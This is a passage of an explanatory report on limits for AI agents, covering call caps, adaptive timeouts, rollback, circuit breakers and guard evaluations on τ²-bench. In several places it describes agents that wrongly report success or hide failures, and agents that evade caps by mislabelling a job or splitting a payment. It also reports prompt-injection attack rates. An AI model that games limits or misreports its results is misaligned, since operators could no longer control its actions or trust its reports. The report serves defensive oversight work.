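If long runs rarely succeeded, a tight limit would stop few runs that were going to succeed. Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. Agents returned to view and edit the same files more often in the expensive attempts. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved.

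These results show that extra spending brings little extra success, but they don't show that a long run is likely to fail. If the most expensive attempt succeeds about as often as the others, cutting it short loses about as many correct solutions as cutting short any other attempt. A limit based on length alone can't separate these successes from failures. The repeated file views could help separate them, but Bai and colleagues found that, for several models, about half of all file actions were repeats anyway.

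All of these figures come from software tasks, where tests can check the result. An agent that handles refunds or invoices may have a much narrower spread, which its operator has to measure.

### When the two bounds cross

A single cap on calls can't always suit every job an agent does. For example, an accounts agent might need up to 40 calls to match one supplier's invoices and up to 600 to reconcile the whole year's ledger. If each call costs $3.33 and the tolerable loss is $500, the cap can't exceed 150 calls, which would stop many year-end runs. A cap of 600 would let those runs finish, but it would also let a stuck invoice run waste about $2,000.

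**Splitting the limit** solves half of the problem. A separate cap of 40 calls for invoice runs limits the loss from each run to $133. Zuplo also recommends separate limits for conversational, batch and autonomous agents, since an autonomous workflow may need three calls or thirty depending on what it finds. The operator can also set limits by tool, for example allowing 1,000 free ledger reads but only 50 paid lookups.

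Each extra category needs its own data, so ten categories at 299 runs each require 2,990 runs, and a year-end job will never produce 299 examples. The limiter also has to assign the category from the user's request. If the model assigned it, the model could get the larger allowance by labelling an invoice job "year-end".

Grouping tasks by how difficult they look works poorly. In Bai and colleagues' data, the correlation between experts' time estimates and token use was only 0.32, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

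Asking the model to predict its own token use doesn't help much either. When Bai and colleagues tried this, the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated. Such predictions may be good enough for an early warning that a run will be expensive. But a limit based on them would stop many normal runs, and an attacker who could influence the model could raise the limit.

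**A soft limit before the hard one** gives people time to react. SPOQ recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. For a cap of 150 calls, those points are 120, 135 and 150. Slowing the agent doesn't reduce the cost of each call, so it is useful only if somebody is available to check on it.

**Extension on approval** can handle the year-end job. The limiter pauses the run at 150 calls, and a person who has seen evidence of progress may grant another 150. A 600-call job needs three approvals, each of which puts another $500 at risk. The size and number of extensions should be fixed, because open-ended approval would remove the upper bound.

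If none of these is practical, the operator can change the work. Cutting the price of a call to $0.83 would let 600 calls fit within $500. Dividing the job into twelve monthly reconciliations might bring each below 150 calls, provided the limiter checks one month's result before starting the next.

### The cost of false trips

At 10,000 legitimate runs a day, a limit that covers 99% of them still stops 100. If a clerk spends three minutes on each stoppage, that takes five hours. If another ten runs a day are really stuck, only about one stoppage in eleven catches a real problem, so the clerk will soon expect every stoppage to be a false alarm.

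Raising the limit reduces false trips but lets each stuck run waste more calls. It also causes more missed trips, since a run that loops for 200 calls and then stops never reaches a limit of 400. The following example of the trade-off assumes 10,000 runs a day, of which ten are stuck and continue until they reach the limit. Each call costs $0.10, and each false trip costs $5 of staff time. The shares of legitimate runs that exceed each limit are invented.

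| Cap on calls | Legitimate runs over the cap | Cost of false trips a day | Cost of stuck runs a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | $2,500 | $50 | $2,550 |
| 150 | 1% | $500 | $150 | $650 |
| 400 | 0.2% | $100 | $400 | $500 |
| 1,500 | 0.02% | $10 | $1,500 | $1,510 |

Of these four caps, 400 is the cheapest. If each false trip cost $50 because it delayed a customer's order, the total would be $1,400 for a cap of 400 and $1,600 for a cap of 1,500, so the best cap would probably fall between them. The loss bound still applies, whatever the averages are.

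Limits on individual calls have to be looser than limits on whole runs, because a run contains many calls. If a time limit wrongly stops one call in 1,000, a run with 500 calls has a 39% chance of having at least one call wrongly stopped (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

*RECEIPT* (2026) examined 107 sessions of real work in which six developers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, over three months. Time limits ended 81 of the agents' 52,953 shell calls, or about 0.15%. Two reviewers independently agreed that 27 of the 81 were loops the agent had written to wait for something, such as a software build or an automatic test. Many of these were probably false trips, although some of the awaited jobs may have hung. The developers all worked on one product, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

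### Timeouts that adapt

An operator could let software adjust the limit to recent measurements instead of choosing a fixed number. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, has done this for decades to set how long it waits for an acknowledgement before resending a packet. It sends needless copies if the timeout is too short and leaves the connection idle if it is too long.

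Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, set out the standard calculation. The sender keeps a running average of the round-trip time, *S*, and a running estimate of how much it varies, *V*. After each new measurement *R*, it updates them in this order:

*V* ← ¾ × *V* + ¼ × |*S* − *R*|

*S* ← ⅞ × *S* + ⅛ × *R*

timeout = *S* + max(*G*, 4 × *V*)

Here *G* is the smallest interval the clock can measure. The first measurement sets *S* to *R* and *V* to half of *R*. If the first reply takes 2 seconds, the timeout is 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 seconds. A second reply after 2 seconds lowers it to 5 seconds, because the delay now looks steadier. A third reply after 4 seconds raises it to 6.5 seconds.

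The timeout should never be below one second. Each time it expires, the sender doubles it to give a congested network more time to recover. The sender normally ignores the timing of any packet it has sent twice, because it can't tell which copy the reply acknowledges. A limiter that learns from an agent needs a similar rule, because an interrupted run doesn't show how long the work would have taken.

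The formula assumes that recent delays are a good guide to the next one and that a long timeout does little harm. Paxson and colleagues consider an attacker who delays packets to raise the timeout, and conclude that the attacker would gain little, since anyone who can delay packets can usually block them.

A higher limit gives a runaway agent more time to spend money. Suppose a limiter applies the TCP formula to an agent's tool calls, with *S* at 2 seconds and *V* at 0.5, so the timeout is 4 seconds. If every call finishes just before the timeout, *V* grows by 75% each time. The timeout rises to 5.75 seconds, then to 8.8, and exceeds ten minutes after ten calls, without any call tripping the limit.

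Even without an attacker, an agent that gradually slows down, or whose loops get longer each week, will raise a limit that depends on its own behaviour. An adaptive limit therefore needs a fixed ceiling, which the operator takes from the loss bound, and it should adjust only in response to runs whose results something other than the agent has verified. Chen and colleagues go further and freeze their budgets before use, so nothing the agent does during a run can change them.

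### Measuring how good a detector is

Instead of prescribing a timeout, a standard could specify how well the timeout has to work. Wei Chen, Sam Toueg and Marcos Aguilera developed measures for this in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, a 2002 paper on distributed computing. A failure detector is a program that listens for regular signals from another computer and reports whether it suspects that the computer has crashed. Three of their measures describe its quality:

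- **Detection time** is the time from a crash until the detector permanently suspects the computer.
- **Mistake recurrence time** is the time between one false suspicion and the next.
- **Mistake duration** is how long a false suspicion lasts before the detector corrects it.

If the average mistake lasts *M* and mistakes begin on average *B* apart, the share of time for which the detector is right about a working computer is

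1 − *M* / *B*

For a limiter, *M* includes the time people need to restart the work. An agent that has one false trip a day and waits 30 minutes for a restart is wrongly stopped about 2% of the time. Halving the restart time would reduce this to about 1% without changing the limit, the same reduction as halving the number of false trips.

In the paper's basic design, the computer sends a signal every η seconds and the detector allows each signal δ seconds to arrive, so it detects a crash within η + δ seconds. If η is 10 and δ is 20, detection takes at most 30 seconds. A larger δ causes fewer mistakes but slower detection. The user states the required detection time and the acceptable rate and duration of mistakes. A procedure then calculates η and δ from these requirements, the share of signals lost, and the mean and variance of signal delay. Sometimes no values of η and δ meet the requirements,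 which means the lower bound exceeds the upper bound.

The method assumes that delays follow a stable pattern and that a failed computer stops sending signals. A looping agent keeps sending them, so the three measures apply to it only if each signal depends on verified progress. With that change, an inspector could test a clause such as "detects a lack of progress within ten minutes, with at most one false trip per 1,000 runs". Unlike a fixed timeout, the clause would suit both fast and slow agents.

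### When starting again is faster

Some runs are long only because of an unlucky start. An agent may spend hours on a wrong idea when a fresh attempt would finish in minutes. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied this problem in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices and always gives a correct answer, but its running time varies.

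If *T* is the length of an attempt and the program restarts after *t* steps, the expected total is

E[min(*T*, *t*)] / P(*T* ≤ *t*)

With restarts, the average number of calls needed to finish is the average length of an attempt with the cutoff, divided by the chance that an attempt finishes in time. Suppose 80% of attempts take 10 calls and the rest take 1,000. Without restarts, the average is 208 calls. With restarts after 10 calls, it is 10 / 0.8 = 12.5.

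Choosing the best cutoff requires knowing the distribution. If every attempt needs 12 calls, a cutoff of 10 means that the program never finishes. For cases where the distribution is unknown, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman devised a schedule that mixes short and long attempts:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After two attempts of a given length, the program makes one of twice that length. With a unit of 10 calls, the 12-call task fails twice and succeeds on the third attempt, after 32 calls in all. A proof shows that the expected total is at most the best possible cutoff's expected total multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that total, and that no schedule can do substantially better without knowing the distribution.

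The proof relies on three conditions that agents often break. Attempts must be independent, but an agent may leave behind half-edited files or a summary that repeats its earlier mistake. The program must recognise a correct result, but an agent may wrongly report success. A restart must also be harmless, which isn't true if the first attempt has already emailed customers.

Restarts also can't help when the task is long or impossible. All eight models failed on the same 100 of Bai and colleagues' problems, and on such a task a restart schedule would continue forever, so the attempts need a shared budget. In the 10-call example, a budget of 120 calls covers the first seven attempts, and then the job ends.

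### Why fixed limits age

A limit can become too low because agents improve and people give them longer jobs. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

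If legitimate jobs grew as quickly as the horizon has since 2024, they would reach a limit set at four times the longest run in 178 days, or in about 13 months at the slower rate. The RTS 6 stress test, set at twice the six-month peak, would also be too low at the faster rate, because jobs would grow fourfold in six months.

METR's figures are a reason to review limits more than once a year, but an operator shouldn't multiply a limit by them. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon also measures human working time, not the number of calls an agent makes, and an agent may finish a five-hour human task in minutes. A 50% success rate is also too low for many businesses to rely on.

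### Setting, recording and revising a threshold

An operator could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Check what the limit covers.** Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. Developers may leave a limit out, set it badly, or put it outside the path that repeats. In one project, a piece of code kept calling the model for as long as the model requested another tool. It had a command to leave a loop, but that command ended only a smaller loop inside the main one.
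2. **Calculate the loss bound** from the highest price of a call, and separately for all the agents that could fail together.
3. **Collect successful runs** for each kind of job under a loose cap, with each result verified and each task counted once.
4. **Compare the two bounds.** If they cross, split the limit, add an approval step or change the work.
5. **Try the limit without enforcing it.** For a few weeks, the limiter records which runs it would have stopped, and staff check a sample of them. The loose cap stays in force meanwhile.
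6. **Freeze the limit** and record how the operator arrived at it.

The record lets a later reviewer see whether the limit still applies. For an invoice-checking agent, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | 150 tool calls per run, including sub-agents; warning at 120 |
| Loss bound | $500 per run; dearest call $2.50; at most 200 calls |
| Legitimate work | 299 verified runs on separate jobs in September; longest 141 calls |
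| Expected false trips | At most 1% of runs, with 95% confidence |
| Valid for | The named versions of the model, harness, prompt and tools |
| Next review | After any change to these versions, or after three months |
| Responsible | The head of accounts, who approved the loss bound |

Between reviews, the number of trips shows whether the workload has changed. If the limit stops 1% of 10,000 daily runs, the count should be between about 80 and 120 on most days, assuming the runs are independent. A week at 150 a day would mean that legitimate jobs have become longer or that more runs are getting stuck. Staff have to examine some of the stopped runs to find out which before raising the limit, because a higher limit would be the wrong response to stuck runs. If the longest legitimate run later reaches 230 calls, the operator can't raise the limit to match, because the loss bound allows only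 200.

TCP's initial timeout is a well-documented example of a revised threshold. The sender has to start with a fixed timeout because a new connection has no measurements yet. Paxson and colleagues lowered this timeout from 3 seconds to 1 second after research showed that more than 97.5% of connections had round trips under 1 second. They also checked eight sets of network records for needless resending. In most sets, the new timeout would have caused it in fewer than 0.1% of connections, but on a wireless college network the figure was about 1.1%. Among connections that had lost their opening packet, between 43% and 87% would have become at least 10% faster. If a connection's opening packet times out, the timeout goes back to 3 seconds when the connection begins to send data.

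## What should happen when a limit is reached?

When a limiter trips, it has to bring the system to a safe state. For most controllers and trains, stopping is enough, though a burning train is safer outside a tunnel than in it. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its computers shut off some functions and keep the essential ones. On an Airbus, some faults switch the controls to a mode with fewer automatic protections while the pilots keep flying. A trading firm can stop sending orders, but it still holds the shares it has already bought by mistake.

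Agents are often in the same position as the trading firm. A task may take several tool calls, and stopping between two of them can leave other systems in a state nobody intended.

### One interrupted task

Suppose a subscription company uses an agent to move 400 customers from an old billing system to a new one. Each customer takes three calls: create an account in the new system, start billing there, and stop billing in the old system. The run has a cap of 500 calls.

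After 166 customers, the agent has made 498 calls. It creates an account for customer 167 and starts the new billing, which brings the total to 500. The next call would stop the old billing, but the limiter blocks it. Unless something changes before midnight, both systems will charge customer 167.

| Response | Customer 167 | The other 233 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the one call | Pays twice | Stay in the old system, because the cap blocks every later call too |
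| Slow the agent down | Pays once, after a short delay | Move slowly |
| Switch to read-only tools | Pays twice, but the agent can report the problem | Stay in the old system |
| Pause for a person | Pays twice if nobody answers by midnight | Wait |
| Roll back | Returns to the old system and pays once | Stay in the old system |
| End the run | Pays twice | Stay in the old system |

Only slowing down and rolling back reliably protect customer 167, and slowing down would let a stuck agent continue past its cap.

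A better limiter would avoid stopping at that point by checking, before each new customer, that at least three calls remain. The run would then end after 498 calls, with 166 customers moved and 234 untouched. The order of the calls matters too. If the agent stopped the old billing before starting the new billing, an interruption would leave the customer uncharged for a night, which is easier to fix than a double charge.

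A limiter can't always wait for a convenient point to stop the agent. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, letting it finish with the current customer could do more damage than stopping it halfway.

### When the check itself fails

A limiter that can't complete its check should normally fail closed, meaning it blocks the call, but a carelessly written rule can allow the call instead. For example, if a rule allows a refund unless the order's status is "refunded", it may allow the payment when the status is missing. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks tool calls against formally specified rules, treats missing data as an error and denies the call.

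Failing closed suits calls that start something, but it can do harm when a call would finish or undo something. If the limiter's database goes down just after the agent starts the new billing for customer 167, failing closed blocks the call that would prevent the double charge. For such cases, the operator can prepare a degraded mode in which the agent may read records and stop duplicate billing but may not move new customers. Like the verified fallback on an aircraft, this mode has to be simple enough to test beforehand.

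The limiter must also make sure that a stopped call has really stopped. Joshi (2026) tested this on a self-built harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command kept running and finished. A model that receives such a report may run the command again.

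### Calls that are safe to repeat

A call is idempotent if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. "Stop billing customer 167" is idempotent, but "charge customer 167 $50" isn't, unless the billing system recognises the second request as a duplicate.

If the connection fails during a call, the agent's log shows that it sent the request but not whether the other system acted on it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an operating layer for agents, points out that a local log or a replay of past steps is therefore not enough. The other system has to keep a record of completed requests, accept repeated requests without causing harm, or provide a way to undo the effect.

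Joshi's harness logs a call before running it. If the harness crashes during the call, it later tells the model that the outcome is unknown and that the model should check before repeating the call. Sankar and colleagues count a single-use operation as used once the limiter sends it, and don't retry it automatically if the outcome is unknown. Under this rule, a payment may fail, but the agent can't make it twice.

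### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state, from which the agent can resume. Restoring it brings back the agent's record of the task but doesn't undo changes the agent made in the billing systems. To reverse those changes, the operator needs compensating actions, which are calls that counteract earlier calls.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to organise them. The designer divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each step a compensating action, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If the task stops after step *k*, the system runs Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁. For customer 167, the system first stops the new billing and then closes the new account.

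The limiter has to include a separate allowance for rollback calls. The agent has already used its 500 calls, so the cap would otherwise block the rollback too. The compensating actions also have to be on the allowlist, and they should be idempotent so that the system can safely retry any that fail.

Compensation can't always restore the original situation. If the new system has already charged the customer, the company can send a refund, but the customer may have overdrawn a bank account in the meantime. Once an email has gone out, the company can only send a correction. If another agent has upgraded customer 167's subscription in the new system, closing the account would destroy that agent's work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design where current software falls furthest short.

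Researchers disagree about who should choose the compensating action. *SagaLLM* (2025) uses the saved inputs, outputs and reasoning from each step to work out what to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which proposes a rival system, objects that SagaLLM prompts a language model to find the compensating call and its inputs, and that the model is more likely to make mistakes as retries accumulate. Depending on the same model for the repair seems unwise when a limiter has just stopped the agent for behaving strangely. An operator with a small, fixed set of tools can pair each action with its compensating action in advance.

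### Circuit breakers

When a service is down, an agent may waste hundreds of calls on retries. A circuit breaker cuts off calls to the failing service for a while. Michael Nygard popularised the software version in his 2007 book *Release It!*. It has three states:

- **Closed:** calls pass through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after a set number of failures in a row, the breaker refuses every call without contacting the service.
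- **Half-open:** after a waiting time, the breaker lets one trial call through. It closes if the call succeeds and opens again if the call fails.

Suppose the billing system goes down at 10:00:00 and recovers 90 seconds later, and an agent calls it once a second. Without a breaker, 90 calls fail. With a breaker that opens after five failures and waits 60 seconds, the first five calls fail, and so does the trial at 10:01:04. The next trial, at 10:02:04, succeeds. The breaker reduces the failures from 90 to six, but the agent resumes 34 seconds after the system recovers. The trial should be a harmless call, such as reading an account, because the system may carry out a request and then fail to reply.

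The breaker also has to count every request sent. In Joshi's harness, one layer of software tried a failing request three times, and a second layer ran the first one six times. The harness sent 18 requests but never showed the user more than "try 2 of 10".

A circuit breaker can safely reset itself after an outage because the service has recovered, but waiting doesn't fix a fault in the agent or its task.

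### The resets on Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on Mars on 4 July 1997 and later began resetting its computer. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is the flight-software leader's account.

The computer ran many tasks with different priorities. Eight times a second, a scheduling task checked that another task had finished distributing data from the instruments. A low-priority weather task sometimes held a lock that the distribution task needed. If medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock, it couldn't release it, so the distribution task missed its deadline and the computer reset itself.

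Each reset preserved the data already collected but postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day. It also left the fault in place. The fault appeared when the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy, so going back to the same work could trigger another reset. The engineers repeated the lander's activities in a laboratory and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They ended the cycle by changing a setting so that a task holding a lock temporarily gets the priority of the task waiting for it. According to *Priority Inversion*, from Dr. Dobb's, they kept one copy of the original software untouched while they patched another, so they would always have a clean version to start from.

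The accounting agent could have entered a similar cycle. If the harness had restarted it automatically after it reached a limit, it would have encountered the same corrupted record again. With a fresh budget each time, it could also have incurred the full tolerable loss repeatedly.

### Who may restart the system?

Reeves still defends automatic resets. The team had designed and tested the spacecraft to survive several of them during its descent through the Martian atmosphere, when nobody on Earth could have helped in time. NASA (2013) reports that shortly before the descent, an unexpected message suggested that the computer might be running the wrong software. The team had barely ten minutes to send a restart command, but didn't want to restart it so close to entry without being sure. Restarting a system in the middle of a task can be dangerous even if it would be harmless while the system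 is idle.

Requiring a person to restart the system lets somebody look for the cause before the system repeats the damage. RTS 6 requires this for trading throttles. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, releasing the button permits a restart but must not start the machine.

There are good arguments against requiring a person to restart the agent. A server that fails for a minute at 2 a.m. could hold up work until morning. If most trips are false alarms, staff may learn to press "restart" without investigating. A person can also make things worse, as Knight's staff did when they removed the correct code from seven servers.

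An operator can allow a few automatic restarts for temporary faults, waiting longer before each one and keeping the original budget. Joshi's harness stops restarting its engine after three crashes in a row and shows the last error. Counting restarts over an hour would be stricter, because one brief success between crashes wouldn't clear the count. A person should decide whether to restart if the agent reaches its loss bound, an attack is suspected, or the outcome of a tool call is unknown. The harness must also distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop, or it may resume work that someone has just halted.

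### What should the model learn about a refusal?

After a refusal, a model may repeat the call, try another approach or report that it can't finish. A bare "denied" does little to help it choose. When Sankar and colleagues added the violated rule and a hint to their refusals, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents later completed 48 refused actions properly, up from 34.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests a permitted next call. The researchers measured how often an agent followed a company's procedures in all five attempts at a task. With Gemma 4 on retail tasks, the rate was 16% without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec (which enforces rules without suggesting a next call) and 40% with MENTOR. The two guards differ in other ways, so the suggestions may not explain the whole gap. But the researchers also saw agents under the other guards keep repeating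 blocked calls.

The right reply depends on the reason for the refusal:

| Reason | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A required step is missing | Complete the step, then request the call again |
| An argument is wrong | Correct it |
| The outcome of an earlier call is unknown | Check before repeating |
| The tool is not on the allowlist | Report that the task needs it |
| The run has reached its limit | Stop and report what is unfinished |

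For customer 167, the limiter could send the model a message that the run has used its 500 calls, that the old billing is still active, and that the model must not try a workaround. Joshi recommends stating who or what refused the action and that it didn't happen, but leaves open whether models obey a ban on workarounds. Details in the message can also help a model evade a rule. If an agent learns that $14,000 exceeds the limit, it might request two payments of $7,000, so the limiter also needs to cap the total.

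Corrections need their own limit. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent can revise a faulty call a set number of times. If the call is still faulty, the guard blocks it permanently and sends a person the full history. How the agent reports a failure also matters. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, accepts an agent that reports a broken tool, but not one that works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

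### How many requests can one person handle?

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to limit how many alarms reach an operator. The main guides are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and Publication 191 from the users' association EEMUA, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Their benchmarks include:

| Situation | Benchmark |
|---|---|
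| Normal operation, EEMUA's target | Fewer than one alarm in ten minutes |
| Normal operation, manageable | One to two in ten minutes |
| First ten minutes after a major upset, manageable | Fewer than ten |
| First ten minutes after a major upset, hard to cope with | More than 20 |

The magazine Chemical Engineering gives the long-term maximum as 12 new alarms an hour, and notes that such targets rest largely on companies' practical experience. The targets also fit Kenexis's estimate that an operator needs five to ten minutes to respond to an alarm, which allows six to twelve an hour. Many plants have struggled to meet the guidance. Of the 37 operator consoles in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), about a third met EEMUA's target for normal operation, and another quarter or so were at the manageable level.

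These numbers weren't meant for approval requests, but they are a useful starting point. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs a day, the limiter stopped 100 legitimate runs and ten stuck ones. One clerk reviewing all 110 in an eight-hour shift would handle nearly 14 an hour, which is above the maximum. If each agent asks for approval twice an hour, one person can supervise at most six agents and will have no time for other work. A clerk can approve a request in five seconds, but probably can't check the supplier, the invoice and the amount in that time.

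Averages also don't show sudden peaks. If a broken tool stops 300 runs at once, the clerk should get one alert about the tool instead of 300 separate requests. Ranking the remaining requests by urgency helps only if few are urgent. ABB gives EEMUA's recommended alarm mix as 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Customer 167's request is high priority because it must be decided by 11 p.m. If nobody answers by then, the limiter should run the compensating actions, because denying the request alone would leave the customer paying twice.

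## Do these restrictions work on language-model agents?

Even when a limiter works as designed, the agent may fail at its task, or a badly written rule may let harmful calls through. Researchers tested for both problems in 2026, mostly on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of companies such as an airline, a shop and a phone provider. The agent gets a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. When the conversation ends, an automatic scorer checks whether the agent completed the task.

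Some of the results are proofs about the limiter, which cover every call as long as their assumptions hold. Others are test measurements, which may not carry over to models, tasks or rules outside the experiment.

### What the proofs cover

LeanGuard's policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A policy can contain three kinds of rules. A permit (*p*) authorises a type of call, a requirement (*r*) adds a condition such as the customer's consent, and a forbid (*f*) blocks a call outright. LeanGuard allows a call only if

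(*p*₁ or *p*₂ or …) and (*r*₁ and *r*₂ and …) and not (*f*₁ or *f*₂ or …) and no rule produced an error

Sankar and colleagues proved that whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the call meets this condition. The proof rules out mistakes in the code that combines and evaluates the rules, but the rules themselves can still be wrong. A language model drafted them from the benchmark's policy text, and people corrected them. The proof can't reveal a clause that both missed.

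The proof also assumes that LeanGuard gets accurate facts and that every consequential call passes through it. In the τ²-bench experiments, a separate model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a change. When that model made a mistake, LeanGuard could correctly apply its rules to false evidence of consent.

Chen and colleagues derive a different guarantee for Bounded Autonomy, their system of token budgets. They derive that a run's total token use can never exceed its global cap, as long as the model provider enforces the maximum length of each output and reports usage correctly. If a call uses more than its reservation, the system ends the run, but the guarantee no longer holds for that run.

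### LeanGuard on five models

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that reported only that a call hadn't run, and once with a guard that also stated the violated rule and gave a hint.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Forbidden calls that changed the database |
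|---|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% | At least 33 |
| Guard with a bare refusal | 68.9% | 0 |
| Guard with a reason and a hint | 70.9% | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the researchers counted violations with the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. The 33 calls are a minimum, since the researchers couldn't tell from the recordings whether customers had consented. They occurred in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded runs, or 2%.

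The experiment is more informative about how much the guard reduced task success. With bare refusals, success fell by 3.8 points, more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). When refusals included reasons and hints, it fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.21). The guard may still have caused this smaller drop, which amounts to about 25 tasks, close to the number of runs in which the guard would have prevented a known violation.

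The loss came from the retail tasks, where success with hints fell by 7.9 points. Success rose by about 2.5 points in the other two domains. In another test, one model attempted the benchmark's official test tasks four times each, and its retail success fell by 11.9 points. One retail rule was stricter than the shop's policy, which may explain some of the loss.

To get a measure independent of LeanGuard's rules, the researchers had the largest Qwen model judge whether each run had broken the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with hints. The judge was also one of the models being tested, and an audit found that it sometimes ignored evidence LeanGuard had checked. Other flags concerned requirements that the Lean rules didn't include.

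Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. It cut the success rate of attacks in the user's request from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agent had no permission to change anything in this test, so its success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The phone-company tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. The agent's success rate on legitimate phone-company tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of attacks in the request fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

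### When a simple check raises success

A guard can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that, on the airline tasks, 78% of the failures observed with a cheap model left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. For example, the cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not whether the airline's policy allows the cancellation, so the agent can cancel a non-refundable ticket and report success.

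The researchers put four checks in front of the tools. Each is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate on 50 tasks, each attempted five times, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%. In a repeat with 15 new attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

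Of the 31 extra successes in the first test, 25 were on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the checks, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The check uses the booking record, so what the customer says doesn't affect the result.

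The four checks were far from equally good. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution:

| What the check requires | Calls blocked | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The policy allows this cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| The agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage changes follow the allowance | 42 | 40 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 0 |

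The baggage check returns the same result every time, and that result is usually wrong, so the check would still pass a test of whether the limiter enforces its rules consistently. When the researchers removed checks one at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation check lowered success.

Simple checks help when a tool accepts calls that the policy forbids, the checks can detect those calls from the database, and agents attempt them. The retail tools already enforce many of their own rules. On eight retail tasks, adding checks changed the number of successful attempts from 40 of 64 to 37. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers attribute most of it to a bug in a check. On a second benchmark, where bad calls usually return an error, their check blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

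The checks may also help stronger models. GPT-5.2's score on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once. They also developed and measured the checks on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. If a check crashes, their software lets the call through. This avoids blocking valid calls by mistake during an experiment, but a system that fails closed would block the call.

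### Turning a written policy into checks

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model extract them from the policy text. Their compiler, also called NOMOS, works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for the clauses. It does this five times, and only rules that appear in a majority of the attempts can survive.
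3. Ordinary code checks each proposed rule against the names and inputs of the available tools, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. The compiler saves the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The model can use only conditions from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the ticket is basic economy". People must first write the code for these conditions, but the limiter can then make decisions without a language model.

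The third step found faults in 36.7% of the proposed airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules. These faults came from the model's extraction and don't imply faults in the company policies.

| Fault in the proposed rule | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It demands confirmation before merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
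| It relies on an input that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It covers every tool and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29** | **7** |

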